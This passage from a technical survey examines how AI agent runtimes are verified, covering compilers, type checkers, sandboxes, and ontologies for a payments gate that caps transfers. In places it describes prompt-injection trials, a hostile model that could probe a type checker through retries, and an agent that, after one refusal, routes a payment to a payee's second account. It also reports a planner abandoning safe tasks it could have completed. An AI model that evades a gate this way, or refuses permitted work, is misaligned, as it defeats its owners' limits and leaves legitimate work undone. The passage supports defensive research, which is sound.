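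*Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (Zhao, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) reuses the later stages of CakeML for Pancake, a very small language for low-level code. It proves that the source program and machine code produce exactly the same observable events if the machine code has enough stack, the memory that holds a program's unfinished function calls. For programs with only a simple form of recursion, the compiler also calculates a sufficient amount of stack, and that calculation is proved correct. The top-level theorem covers only programs that start at their main function, so it doesn't yet cover the functions in a driver that other software calls later. A payments gate that starts once and then answers a call for each transfer would have the same gap.

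### Checking one compilation at a time

Translation validation leaves the compiler unproved and checks its output after each run. A validator takes a source program and its compiled version and tries to prove that *B(C) ⊆ B(S)* for that pair alone. The compiler can then be arbitrarily large and unreliable, because a company would ship only output that passes.

Thomas Sewell, Myreen and Gerwin Klein did this in 2013 for the seL4 kernel, whose 9,500 lines of C already had a correctness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. They started from the binary that the ordinary compiler gcc produced. For each function, a tool working in HOL4 used a formal model of the ARM processor to derive a logical description of what the machine code does. Another tool converted the C function, with the meaning that the Isabelle proof gives it, into the same simple format. The validator then looked for matching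 points in the two descriptions, including places where two loops advance together. Automatic solvers tried to prove that every path through the binary corresponds to a path through the C code with the same results.

At gcc's first optimisation level, the method worked for every function the earlier proof covered, and at the second it worked for most of them. Like the earlier proof, it left out hand-written assembly routines and the memory accesses that control hardware.

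The seL4 team could have compiled the kernel with CompCert instead. Monniaux and Boulmé quote the reason they didn't from Gernot Heiser, who leads the kernel's design. CompCert's proof uses a different logic from the Isabelle proofs, and the team couldn't be certain that the two rested on the same assumptions about C. The proofs can be combined only if C has the same meaning in both. A runtime builder who verifies a gate with one tool and compiles it with another also has to check that both tools use the same semantics for the gate's language.

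Translation validation can fail on a correct binary because the solvers cannot always match it to its source, so a new version of the compiler might break the check without introducing any error. Zhao and colleagues, among them Heiser, describe program-by-program validation as "fragile" and give this as a reason for having a verified compiler for Pancake. This is compatible with using translation validation for the kernel, which already existed in C, whereas Pancake's designers could fix the language's meaning before anybody wrote a driver. But Zhao and colleagues proved their driver correct by translating it for another verifier, Viper, so that translation also has to agree with the compiler about what Pancake programs mean.

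The methods can also work together. In CompCert, ordinary OCaml code chooses which values to keep in the processor's registers, and a verified checker validates the choices.

### Code that comes out of a proof assistant

CompCert uses extraction to get from Rocq to OCaml. An extraction tool takes definitions from a proof assistant, removes the parts that exist only for proofs, and writes out the rest as an ordinary program. The running code then comes from the same definitions the proof is about, so nobody has to write the program twice.

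Extracted code can violate a property proved in Rocq when it calls outside code. In Rocq's logic, a function always returns the same result for the same input. Monniaux and Boulmé give an example in which a program calls an outside function twice and compares the results. The results are provably equal in Rocq, but they differ when the extracted program runs because the outside function is a counter that increases with each call.

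For the payments gate, the outside function might be the directory lookup. Suppose the gate looks up "Harbour Print" once to choose the counter and again to address the payment. The logic models the lookup as a function, so the proof assumes both lookups return the same answer. If somebody edits the directory between them, the gate checks one recipient's total and pays another. Looking up the recipient once and reusing the answer prevents this, but the program can be verified without that fix.

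Extraction is also part of McCann's evidence for Mashin. In some passages of his paper, he says that the component that makes the decisions is extracted Rocq code, but in another he says that he has not extracted Rocq code to the runtime's language. Both can be true if the component is an OCaml program inside a system written in Elixir. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of the tests. According to one section, they compare the running system with a reference interpreter, which is 148 lines of Elixir that someone transcribed from the Rocq specification. According to the conclusion, they compared the Rocq model with that interpreter and did not test the running system directly. The tests are evidence about the deployed software if the first account is right and the transcription is accurate, but under the second account they mostly check the transcription.

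The fault at input 188 did come from the real system. Two of its parts used different names for the permission to run a command, so the system refused an action that the specification allowed. Ordinary tests had missed the problem because each part was consistent on its own. The fault did not let any forbidden action through.

### Cedar: a model in Lean and a product in Rust

Amazon's engineers considered extraction for the policy language Cedar and decided against it. In *How We Built Cedar*, Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024) explain that they could have written the whole product in Lean and shipped the C code that Lean generates. The Lean version was fast enough, taking a median of 6 microseconds to decide a request in their tests, compared with 10 for the Rust version. But few programmers know Lean, it lacks many useful libraries, and an engineer might have to trace generated C back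 to its source after a failure in production. C also does nothing to contain memory errors, so a bug in Lean's compiler could become a security problem.

Cedar instead has two versions, a model in Lean and production code in Rust. The Lean model favours readability and has 1,673 lines, with another 5,714 lines of proofs about it. The production code has 15,693 lines. Every day, a testing program runs both versions on random policies, data and requests, usually millions of them. Any difference is a bug in one or the other. For parts with no Lean model, such as the code that reads policy text, the program tests general properties, for example that printing a policy and reading it back gives the same policy.

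| Method | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems about the Lean model | 4 | The checker that looks for mistakes in policies could run forever |
| Comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The two versions measured the length of a string in different units |
| Testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | The formatter dropped some comments |

The model was wrong in some of the ten disagreements. For example, it rejected a valid way of writing an internet address. Comparison therefore also tests the specification, which a proof about the specification can't always do.

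Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the random tests missed. Three needed inputs that the generator almost never produced, three needed malformed policies or data descriptions that it was not built to produce, and three were in functions that the tests never called. One of the first three is the endless run that the proof uncovered. Another, which millions of random inputs failed to find, was a wrong implementation of Cedar's `in` operator. Such an error is especially serious in software that grants access, because the operator decides questions such as whether a user belongs to a group.

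### What agreement on random inputs shows

If *n* independent random tests all agree, we can put an upper limit on how often the two versions differ. If a random input has probability *p* of revealing a difference, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is *(1 − p)ⁿ*, which falls to 5% when *p* is about *3/n*. After 70,000 tests without a disagreement, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 23,000 inputs drawn the same way would reveal a difference.

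McCann's 70,000 inputs are 10,000 for each of seven properties. Only one of these is agreement on whether to allow an action. Another, for example, is whether more trusted programs keep all the permissions of less trusted ones. The limit for the allow-or-refuse decision is therefore about 1 in 3,300, and an assistant that makes 20 payments a day reaches 3,300 in under six months. McCann (2026) nevertheless writes in *Intent-Driven Computing* that these tests validate "that the implementation matches the specification", which is more than any such test can show. He also likens this standard of evidence to seL4's, but the seL4 developers have a proof about their C code.

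Even the limit applies only to inputs like those the generator produces. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a generator for whole numbers that returns 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time, 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. It can produce every number, so it passes the usual checks on generators, but it almost never produces one above 30.

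Suppose a team tests the payments gate with dollar amounts from this generator, in sequences of 20 payments. The amounts average 1 dollar, so a typical sequence adds up to about 20 dollars. None of 70,000 sequences would come near 500 dollars, so a gate with no cap would match the model every time.

Covering every line of the program doesn't solve this. Cedar's generator reached full line coverage in one of its tests, yet 35.5% of the conditions it wrote were just "true" or "false". The team added a generator that brought the share down to 9.7%. Ng and colleagues offer a more systematic remedy in Basalt, a Lean library that lets users run a generator and prove facts about the same generator's probabilities. They have used it on generators for Cedar. A payments team could use it to prove, say, that at least a tenth of its test sequences cross the cap.

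Like a comparison of two translations of one policy, these tests also can't reveal a mistake that both versions share.

### When the compiler is the gate

In the cases above, the compiler translates a program that the runtime's developers wrote. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, TACIT, in which the agent writes a short Scala program instead of a tool call. The Scala compiler refuses to compile programs that could exceed the agent's permissions.

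TACIT relies on capabilities, which are values in a program that give access to something, such as a folder or a network connection. Capture checking, a new part of Scala, records in each value's type which capabilities that value can reach. Secret data arrives in a wrapper, and the agent's code can work on the contents only through functions whose types show that they reach no capabilities. A function that counts the words in a secret contract compiles, but one that also writes the contract to a file does not, because its type shows that it can reach the file.

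Odersky and colleagues ran two models through 131 trials each, in which either the files contained hidden instructions or the user asked for secrets directly. With the wrapper, no secret appeared in any output. Without it, one model's output was free of secrets in 98.5% of trials and the other's in 91.6%. On AgentDojo's standard tasks, TACIT blocked every injected instruction except one. The agents did about as well writing Scala as they did with ordinary tool calls, slightly better on customer-service tasks and slightly worse on software repairs (41.7% against 43.3%).

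The compiler rejected the leaks that these models tried, but the trials don't test whether it would reject everything it should, and the guarantee depends on that. Odersky and colleagues count the Scala compiler, their capability library and the system that runs the compiled code as trusted. Capture checking is still an experimental feature. Zhao and colleagues point out that most practical languages have type systems that have known holes or that nobody has proved sound, and that even small changes to a language can invalidate a soundness proof. They also cite a case where the Rust compiler accepted code as memory-safe and produced a program that was not.

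Monniaux and Boulmé offer the reassurance that careful developers are unlikely to stumble on an obscure bug in a proof tool. That reassurance is also weaker when a compiler is the gate. In TACIT, the untrusted model writes the compiler's input, and Odersky and colleagues assume that the model may be fully hostile. After a rejection, the agent reads the error message and tries again. On the customer-service tasks, between 0.3% and 7.9% of programs needed a retry, usually one or two, mostly because of ordinary slips. But a determined model could use the same loop to probe the type checker repeatedly, so years of ordinary use by Scala programmers are weak evidence of how well the checker would hold up against one.

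Some of the protection doesn't depend on types. At run time, the library rejects paths outside the permitted folder. Scala can't control external commands the agent starts, so Odersky and colleagues recommend running them in a sandbox.

Sandboxes often depend on a compiler too. WebAssembly is a portable instruction format, which McCann also uses to keep parts of Mashin from causing effects of their own. A host program translates WebAssembly modules into machine code and gives each module its own block of memory, which it may not access beyond. To save time, many hosts don't check each access but leave a large unused zone after the block, so that a stray access lands there and stops the module. This works only if the compiler never produces machine code that computes an address beyond the zone.

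In March 2023, the developers of Wasmtime, a widely used host, published an advisory about a failure of this assumption, with a severity score of 9.9 out of 10. Addresses in WebAssembly have at most 33 bits, but on one family of processors Wasmtime's compiler could produce code that computed addresses of up to 35 bits, which reach well past the zone. A module could therefore read or change memory outside its own, even though the definition of WebAssembly was sound and the module had passed every check. Alexa VanHattum and colleagues later built Crocus, a tool that uses a solver to check the individual rules by which this compiler replaces WebAssembly operations with machine instructions. They reported in 2024 that Crocus could detect this bug and had found two new ones.

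### A compiler that somebody has tampered with

All of these faults are accidents. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deliberate one in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker could change a compiler so that it adds a secret way in whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code can see this change, so the attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source code and add both changes to any compiler it builds. The attacker then builds the tampered compiler and restores the original source code. Compiling the clean source with the tampered compiler now produces another tampered compiler. Someone could read the source code of the compiler and the password program line by line and find nothing wrong.

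Inspecting source code therefore can't rule out tampering in a compiler that took part in building itself. A proof about source code has the same limit. For example, CompCert's theorem wouldn't reveal that a tampered OCaml compiler had altered CompCert's executable. Translation validation can detect such changes in the program it examines. If gcc had added behaviour to the seL4 functions that Sewell et al. checked, the proof for those functions should have failed. However, the validator is itself a compiled program, so its own compiler could have tampered with it.

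David Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, which he developed in a 2005 paper and a 2009 dissertation. Call the suspect compiler's executable *A* and its published source code *s*. Wheeler's method needs a second compiler *T* from a different origin. In the common case, where the makers built *A* by compiling *s* with an earlier copy of the same compiler, it works like this:

1. Compile *s* with *A* and confirm that the result is identical to *A*. This shows that the build is repeatable.
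2. Compile *s* with *T*, and call the result *X*. *X* will differ from *A* byte for byte, because *T* chooses different instructions. But if *T* does its job, *X* behaves as *s* prescribes.
3. Compile *s* with *X*, and call the result *Y*.
4. Compare *Y* with *A*, bit by bit.

If *A* contains no hidden change, *A* and *X* are two executables of the same source program, so they must produce the same output when both are given *s*. *Y* therefore equals *A*. If *A* contains a hidden change that it passes on to the compilers it builds, *X* doesn't have that change, and *Y* differs from *A*.

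The conclusion rests on several assumptions. *T* must compile *s* correctly, and *s* must not depend on anything the language leaves open, or *X* and *A* could differ without any tampering. The compiler must be deterministic, so it can't, for example, write the current time into its output. The machines that run the steps and the program that compares the files must not be compromised. Finally, *T* must not contain the same hidden change as *A* or any other tampering that affects this job, though unrelated tampering is acceptable. The person doing the check can choose *T* long after the attack, which makes it hard for an attacker to have prepared every candidate.

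A match shows that *A* corresponds to *s*. It does not show that *s* is free of bugs or malicious code, but people can now look for both by reading *s*.

Reproducible builds make such comparisons routine. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source code, tools and settings gets an identical file. The company that runs the payments gate could then have two outside parties rebuild it and compare the results. If an attacker had broken into the machine that made the official version and altered the file, the results would not match. But if everybody uses the same tampered compiler, everybody gets the same tampered file. Developers of GNU Guix, a system for distributing software, have worked on this problem by reducing the compiled code that a build starts from. They reported in 2023 that they could build more than 22,000 packages starting from a single executable of 357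 bytes, which is small enough for a person to check by hand.

Rebuilding also can't detect a problem in the files everyone builds from. In 2024, an engineer discovered a back door in xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Part of it was in the release archives, which one of the project's maintainers had prepared and signed, but not in the public source repository. Anyone who rebuilt xz from those archives would have reproduced the back door exactly.

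## The ontology: the terms in which actions and harms are described

The formal rule limits how much each Recipient can get in a day, so its effect depends on how somebody defined Recipient. If that definition is bad, the machine code will be wrong in the same way, even if both compilers work perfectly.

### What an ontology contains

An ontology consists of classes, relations, axioms and facts. Classes are the kinds of thing it covers, which for the payments assistant are Transfer, Recipient, Day and Amount. Relations connect members of these classes. For example, *to* links a Transfer to a Recipient, and *on* links it to a Day. Axioms are general statements, such as "every Transfer has exactly one Recipient". Facts are statements about particular things, such as "transfer 881 is a Transfer", "transfer 881 went to Harbour Print" and "the Amount of transfer 881 was 350 dollars".

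Many ontologies are written in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, whose standard gives every statement an exact meaning. The axioms form the TBox, *T*, and the facts form the ABox, *A*, so an ontology is a pair *O = (T, A)*. An interpretation assigns a set of things to each class, a set of pairs to each relation and a thing to each name. The ontology entails a statement *φ*, written *O ⊨ φ*, if *φ* is true in every interpretation that makes all of *O* true. *O* is consistent if such an interpretation exists.

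A database schema only fixes which records a program can store, for example a table of transfers with a column for the account number. An ontology has axioms, from which a program called a reasoner can derive facts that nobody entered. For example, given the axiom that everyone who sends an invoice is a Supplier and the fact that Harbour Print has sent one, the reasoner can derive that Harbour Print is a Supplier.

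A policy uses the ontology's terms to state which sequences of actions are allowed, and policies with a cap of 500 dollars or 5,000 could use the same four classes. A world model describes how the AI system's environment changes, as in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees. For payments, the model might include how long the bank takes to settle a transfer and how often it returns one.

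### Consistency and adequacy

Software can check whether an ontology is consistent. If an axiom gives every Recipient exactly one account, but the directory lists two different accounts for the Recipient Harbour Print, the axiom and the directory cannot both be true, and a reasoner will report the contradiction. The check is important because an inconsistent ontology entails every statement, including "this transfer is allowed".

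Adequacy, the match between the ontology and the world, is relative to the rule the ontology serves. Let *w* be a day of real payments, and let *α(w)* be the sequence of formal actions that represents it when every adapter reports accurately. The ontology is adequate for a policy *P* if, for every *w* that could happen,

*α(w) ∈ Allowed(P)* ⟹ the owner would agree that *w* keeps to the rule

If the reverse implication fails, the gate refuses payments the owner would have accepted.

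Suppose the payments ontology defines a Recipient as an account number, because the bank's interface identifies payees that way. Ruth Olsen, a freelance illustrator, has a current account and a savings account, and sometimes puts one on her invoices and sometimes the other. On Tuesday the assistant pays 500 dollars into each, so she receives 1,000 dollars even though the cap is 500.

Both counters read 500. The formal record contains two Transfers to two Recipients, and neither Recipient is over the limit. The proof about the cap and the refinement proof are both valid, the compiler preserves the program's meaning, and the proof checker works correctly. A reasoner finds no contradiction, because each account number corresponds to exactly one Recipient.

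The best protection against a policy compiler that counted payments by account was to prove a separately stated property, that no recipient gets more than 500 dollars a day. But if the ontology treats each account as a Recipient, the proof succeeds despite the error, because the property uses the same term. Olsen could then open ten accounts and receive 5,000 dollars a day without violating the property.

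### How an ontology goes wrong

Olsen's case merges two kinds of thing, an account and the person who holds it. Merging can also be a reasonable design choice. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (Shrestha, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner for an agent's tool calls whose model records whether a latitude is available but not which city it belongs to, because the values aren't known until the calls run. For a request about the weather in Paris and Nice, the planner schedules one city lookup, and a language model adds the one for Nice during the run. Another model checks afterwards whether each forecast was for the right city. Shrestha and colleagues point out that for a tool with side effects, a check after the call can't undo an action on the wrong target. A payments planner that recorded only "an account number is available" could pay Harbour Print's invoice into Olsen's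 account.

The ontology can also lack a class for something the assistant can do, such as setting up standing orders. An order to pay a supplier 400 dollars every day may then enter the records as a single Transfer of 400. The next day the bank pays another 400, but the counter stays at zero, so the assistant can send 500 more.

Even when the classes are right, a real case can be put in the wrong one. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes an agent at a Vietnamese bank that screened new customers against a United Nations sanctions list. In shadow mode, running alongside the bank's normal process, it handled 27 cases correctly and missed two matches because a rule for writing Vietnamese names in plain Latin letters dropped the accent marks. The equivalent in the payments runtime is a directory that lists one supplier under two spellings.

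Finally, the invariant, the statement that must always hold, can be badly written even when everything is in the right class. Suppose the cap counts only transfers the bank has confirmed. The assistant sends three payments of 400 dollars to Harbour Print within a minute, before any confirmation arrives. The confirmed total is zero at each check, so the gate allows all 1,200 dollars.

### An expert writes the ontology and a model derives the rest

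*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) divides the work between an expert in the field and a language model. The expert writes the ontology, starting from Basic Formal Ontology, a small set of general categories such as things, processes and roles. The language model lists the data that each process reads or writes, groups processes that share data, and defines a worker role for each group. It also derives the invariants from the ontology's policy rules and from the conditions that must hold before each process can begin.

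Sterling divides the work this way because studies have found language models worse than people at creating ontologies, though one benchmark found them better at reasoning over an existing one. Models can create ontologies better than novice engineers, apparently because people have already documented so many subjects. When researchers gave models well-structured gibberish, the models could not organise it.

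Agentic Redux runs the workers, which only propose changes. A central program, the meta-agent, checks each proposal against the invariants before it changes the shared state. Sterling illustrates the need for this with two agents that share a budget of 100,000 dollars, where one may spend 45,000 and the other 60,000. If each sees only its own spending, they can spend 105,000 together. The meta-agent sees both, so it approves one and refuses the other.

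Sterling proves that if the system starts in a state that satisfies the invariants, every state it can reach also satisfies them, whatever the models and tools return. An oracle stands in for the models' and tools' responses, as in Moon and Varshney's soundness theorem.

One of Sterling's applications decides whether Arizona's public health insurance will pay for a drug test. The insurance covers up to three detailed laboratory tests in 90 days for a patient whose last positive result was at least 90 days ago, but only one every seven days for a patient with a more recent positive. A patient, David, has a negative laboratory test on 23 March. On 26 March a quick screening test detects opioids, which moves him to the stricter category, so the insurance won't cover a second laboratory test that day. A billing agent using the previous day's category would expect payment, but the meta-agent has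 the current category and refuses.

The refusal is right only if a positive screening test is enough to change the category. If the insurer's rule required a laboratory confirmation first, the meta-agent would turn down valid claims and log a reason for each. Sterling's threat model explicitly excludes this problem. If an invariant doesn't express the real policy, the system still enforces the invariant and misbehaves. The abstract's claim that executions are "semantically guaranteed to be correct" therefore means that they satisfy the declared invariants.

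A second application, which manages reports of security flaws to software makers, has an invariant with the same weakness as the payments cap. The invariant limits how many reports one maintainer receives in a given period, to avoid overloading people, but it counts each organisation's reports separately. A volunteer who maintains software for two organisations could therefore receive twice the limit.

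The derivation step adds another risk, because the language model may wrongly decide that a rule concerns only one worker's data. The meta-agent enforces invariants that involve the data of at least two workers, but Sterling allows a single worker to enforce any others. A worker could then enforce the misclassified rule, even though workers may be faulty under the theorem's assumptions. Sterling reports success with seven problem areas and three architectures, but does not give the number of derived invariants that were wrong at first.

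### Why no proof can establish adequacy

Sterling's exclusion reflects a limit that a stronger theorem could not remove. The argument starts from the soundness of the logic, which means that a provable conclusion is true in every interpretation that makes the assumptions true.

Adequacy, however, concerns one interpretation, in which "Recipient" means the people and companies the owner had in mind. If the owner had nothing so definite in mind, and would need a moment to decide about joint accounts, the formal term has even less to match.

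The next premise is that the assumptions are also true under interpretations nobody intended. Olsen's two accounts show this for the payments runtime, because every axiom holds whether "Recipient" means a person or an account. The proof is valid for both meanings, so we can't use it to tell them apart.

Engineers can add assumptions to rule out unintended interpretations, but each new term must also be matched to the world. Suppose they add classes for Account and Person and a relation *holder* between them, then apply the cap to each Person. This excludes the account reading, but *holder* could mean whoever is named on the account or whoever can withdraw the money. The two differ if Olsen's second account is in the name of a company she owns. Defining *holder* with further terms leaves the same problem for those terms, and it is settled only when somebody looks at a contract or a bank record.

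These premises imply that no proof inside the system can establish adequacy. People may still have good evidence for it, and adding *holder* can still help, because it is much easier to check whether the bank's record of an account holder is correct than to settle what "Recipient" means. A clerk can check the records one account at a time.

### Refusing whatever the ontology doesn't cover

Designing the gate to refuse any action it can't classify is sound advice, but it protects against only one of the errors described above, and not in every case. Many engineers would say this rule makes adequacy matter less than argued here, because gaps in the ontology would then block some useful work but lose the company no money. Moon and Varshney's typed actions apply the rule strictly, because the agent can't even express an action outside the declared type.

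| Error | Payments example | Does refusing unclassified actions help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing kind | No class for standing orders | Only if the order isn't recorded as an ordinary Transfer |
| Two kinds merged | A Recipient is an account | No, both accounts are valid Recipients |
| Wrong classification | One supplier under two spellings | No, both entries are valid |
| Badly stated invariant | Only confirmed transfers count | No, every transfer is valid |

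Denying by default guards against actions that the runtime can't classify, but not against actions it misclassifies, because those still match a category in the ontology.

Refusals can also leave safe tasks undone, and when this happens often, it creates pressure to loosen the rules. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic*, tested a system called VIRF, which checks a language model's plans for a household robot against a safety ontology. When VIRF only rejected unsafe plans, the planner gave up on 33.0% of the tasks it could have completed safely. When VIRF also explained which rule the plan broke and why, the share fell to 20.2%.

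### Open and closed worlds

The ontology's design includes how the runtime treats missing facts. Most databases use the closed-world assumption, under which a statement that isn't recorded or derivable is false. OWL uses the open-world assumption, under which such a statement is unknown.

Wu and colleagues chose open-world reasoning for VIRF because a robot's cameras miss things. If no sensor has reported whether a liquid is flammable, a closed-world checker treats it as non-flammable and may let the robot put it near a flame. VIRF can treat the fact as unknown and ask the user.

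The danger the paper describes depends on how the rule is phrased. A closed-world checker treats any unrecorded fact as false, so "refuse if the liquid is flammable" lets an unlabelled bottle through, while "allow only if the liquid is non-flammable" stops it. In the paper's stove example the result is safe, because the checker rejects a plan to cook on a stove that nobody has recorded as working.

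For Ruth Olsen, the more important difference concerns names. In a database, two account numbers normally stand for two separate things. In OWL, two names may refer to the same thing unless an axiom says otherwise, so a reasoner won't assume that two accounts have different holders. A cautious gate could therefore release a payment only if the cap is respected in every interpretation that fits the known facts. It would treat all accounts without a known holder as if they might belong to one person, so thirty such accounts would share a single allowance of 500 dollars a day. This would be safe but almost useless, though it would give the company a strong reason to find out who holds the accounts.

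Wu and colleagues discuss a weakness of open-world reasoning. VIRF rejects a plan if it leads to a state that the ontology classifies as unsafe. If the ontology has no axiom against putting a cat in a microwave, the resulting state is not provably unsafe. Wu and colleagues reduce the problem with general axioms, such as a rule against heating living organisms, which covers cats, dogs and hamsters. Somebody must still have thought of the rule, and the ontology must classify a cat as a living organism.

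Experiments by Wu and colleagues show how much depends on having the right axioms. They ran VIRF on SafeAgentBench, a set of simulated household tasks, with hand-verified facts about each scene, and varied the source of the ontology's axioms.

| Version | Plans with a hazardous action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 11.9% | 56.8% |
| VIRF, axioms drawn from safety documents | 11.0% | 57.8% |
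| VIRF, axioms written by hand | 1.0% | 70.4% |
| VIRF, both sets of axioms | 0.0% | 77.3% |

The reasoner worked equally well in all three versions of VIRF, so the difference between 11% and zero comes from what the axioms covered. The document-based axioms did badly partly because 28% of them covered food safety and chemical hazards, which SafeAgentBench's kitchen tasks did not include. An agent could therefore take no hazardous actions on the benchmark and still have no axioms about food safety, such as how to handle raw chicken.

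### Putting a number on adequacy

The company can measure how often its ontology gets real cases wrong. It could pick 300 past payments at random and ask a clerk who actually received each one. If the clerk finds no mismatches, the rule of three (3 divided by the sample size) gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1 payment in 100 has the wrong Recipient.

This evidence is useful, but it comes from ordinary past payments, which differ from the requests an agent makes after a refusal. If the gate refuses a second payment to Olsen's current account, the assistant may well try to pay into Olsen's savings account instead.

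Another way to limit the damage is to add a rule whose terms are harder to get wrong. For example, a cap of 2,000 dollars a day on all money leaving the company's account doesn't use the term Recipient. It doesn't stop Olsen from receiving 1,000 dollars, but it holds no matter how badly the ontology classifies people and accounts, as long as the amounts, days and list of payment types are right.

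### Ontologies that change

A company's ontology has to change as its tools and suppliers do, and each change could break something that worked. *SecureGARD* (Xiong, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime that revises its own ontology between deployments under strict conditions. In its axioms, an action can require, establish, invalidate or observe a state. For example, sending a file might require a verified recipient, and looking up a contact might observe one. The gate marks each proposed action as ready, waiting for a missing requirement, or forbidden.

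A language model proposes new axioms from summaries of training runs, and the system accepts a revision only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Evidence from several independent tasks supports the change, and the change corrects the training cases that prompted it.
- The revised TBox is logically consistent, according to HermiT, a reasoner for OWL.
- Every statement on a protected list still follows from the revised TBox.
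- The revision is compatible with separate validation cases, which can veto an axiom but never support one.

If several revisions qualify, the system picks the smallest. It then freezes the TBox, so an agent in use can add facts about its current task but no axioms. Revisions also can't expand the agent's authority, because a separate boundary outside the revisable axioms sets it.

Xiong and colleagues developed the ontology on AgentDojo, then tested it unchanged on another benchmark, ASB. After they added 24 axioms, the share of ASB attacks that succeeded fell from 4.3% to zero. All six protected statements survived, and the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 36.5% to 34.8%.

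The ontology only partly explains why no attack succeeded in 477 attacked runs on AgentDojo. A filter that cleans up tool output changed something in 421 of these runs. The agent proposed an action that served the attack in 38 runs. The gate rejected or delayed such an action in 13 runs, and such an action went ahead in 26 without achieving the attack's goal. Switching off reasoning about states raised the attack success rate to 0.21%, or one run.

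The revision procedure also limits proposed axioms to the four relations and the classes already in the vocabulary. In the payments runtime, it can learn that a transfer requires a verified recipient, but it cannot create a class to distinguish accounts from people. Someone has to add that class by hand.

Doing so raises a problem that Peter de Blanc analysed in his 2011 paper *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent has a goal stated in terms of its model of the world, then replaces that model with a better one that lacks those terms. For simple cases, de Blanc suggests looking for a mapping between the states of the two models that makes the effects of actions match as closely as possible, and using it to translate the goal. He wrote about an agent's own goals, but an owner's rule can lose its meaning in the same way.

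Suppose that at noon on Tuesday the company switches from counting by account to counting by holder. Harbour Print has received 350 dollars in one account and 400 in another. The sensible mapping adds the two counters to get 750, so the runtime starts under the new ontology in a state that already breaks the cap. Sterling's theorem assumes a starting state that satisfies the invariants, so it doesn't apply. Switching at midnight, when every counter is zero, would avoid the problem. This would be harder with a yearly limit, because its counters reset only once a year.

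### The dispute over world models

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes a much more ambitious plan, which critics have faulted mainly on adequacy. Under the plan, AI systems should come with high-assurance quantitative guarantees, each based on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model doesn't have to be complete, but it should include every future effect relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should be a conservative over-approximation, meaning that it allows everything that can really happen and perhaps more, so a specification that holds in the model also holds in reality. For example, if a bank fee varies between 0 and 15 dollars, a payments gate can count every payment as 15 dollars larger, and the cap will hold whatever fee the bank charges in that range.

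Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), objects that most of the world isn't like bank fees. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to complete symbolic rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong proofs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a software testing specialist, says the biological models such proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomes formally verified software but doesn't regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

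The later post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the programme and treats these two critiques as the most substantive. A commenter on the post called it "risible" to claim that over-approximations could be both sound and informative. An over-approximation broad enough to be safe may allow so much that no useful system satisfies the specification. In another comment, a reader asked for a sound over-approximation of human psychology, which an AI system might exploit.

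Defenders answer that guarantees in cryptography and aircraft control are valuable without a perfect model, and that a monitor could detect signs that the model is wrong and switch the system to a safe mode. The commenter who used the word "risible" likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee. That is a fair point against an unconditional guarantee, but when a guarantee depends on a model, engineers have a good reason to monitor whether the model still fits, and its assumptions help them decide what to watch.

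How well an agent runtime's formal terms can describe a harm depends on the harm. Money has units, banks keep records of who holds which account, and a cautious estimate of a fee has almost no downside. Nobody has comparable terms for "a message that manipulates the reader". A company could define that class and prove theorems about it, but the critics' doubts would apply in full. It makes sense to reserve a verified gate for rules whose terms have a settled meaning outside the software, and to use other safeguards for the rest.

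### Methods for checking an ontology

Ontology engineers often start with competency questions, which are questions the ontology must be able to answer. Michael Grüninger and Mark Fox set out this method in 1995. For the payments ontology, one question could be "How much has Ruth Olsen received today across all her accounts?" If Recipient means account, nobody can express this question, so the fault shows up before anyone has written a policy. But the list helps only if somebody thinks of a payee with two accounts. Xiong and colleagues' protected statements work in a similar way during revisions, since each is a question whose answer must not change.

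A reasoner can search for contradictions at any time with little computation, and this catches some errors of fact. Wu and colleagues gave VIRF deliberately faulty scene descriptions, including an object recorded as both plastic and metal, and in every case it stopped to ask instead of going ahead. The check depends on two statements disagreeing, so it misses a wrong statement that nothing else contradicts.

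Tuan and Sanyal generate test cases from the ontology. For each regulation, their method produces a case where the agent should apply it and a case where the agent should reject a violation, with extra cases just above and below any numerical threshold. In a pilot with 1,800 test scenarios for finance, banking, insurance and healthcare, the tests covered 48.3% of 125 legal requirements, compared with 33.1% for tests built around invented customer types. The method's advantage over asking a language model for tests was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The tests also inherit the ontology's errors, because the method uses the ontology both to choose the tests and to judge the answers. For example, if the ontology defines Recipient as an account, the method would never generate a test where one owner has two accounts.

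Moon and Varshney address a different risk, that a language model which can read a program will write a specification that merely restates what the program does. Their information barrier hides the code from the model while it drafts the safety property, showing it only the typed interface and a template. A later step can read the code to model the program but cannot change the property. The property therefore carries no information about the code beyond what is in the interface, the template and the model's weights. The weights may contain some, since PocketFlow is open source and the model may have seen it in training.

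Each specification must then pass three gates:

1. **Resolution:** Dafny can read the specification and check its types within 30 seconds.
2. **Vacuity:** Dafny rejects a version of the proof with its main invariant reduced to almost nothing and its supporting arguments deleted. If it accepts that version, the specification demanded too little.
3. **Discrimination:** Dafny rejects a version in which a language model has planted a plausible mistake.

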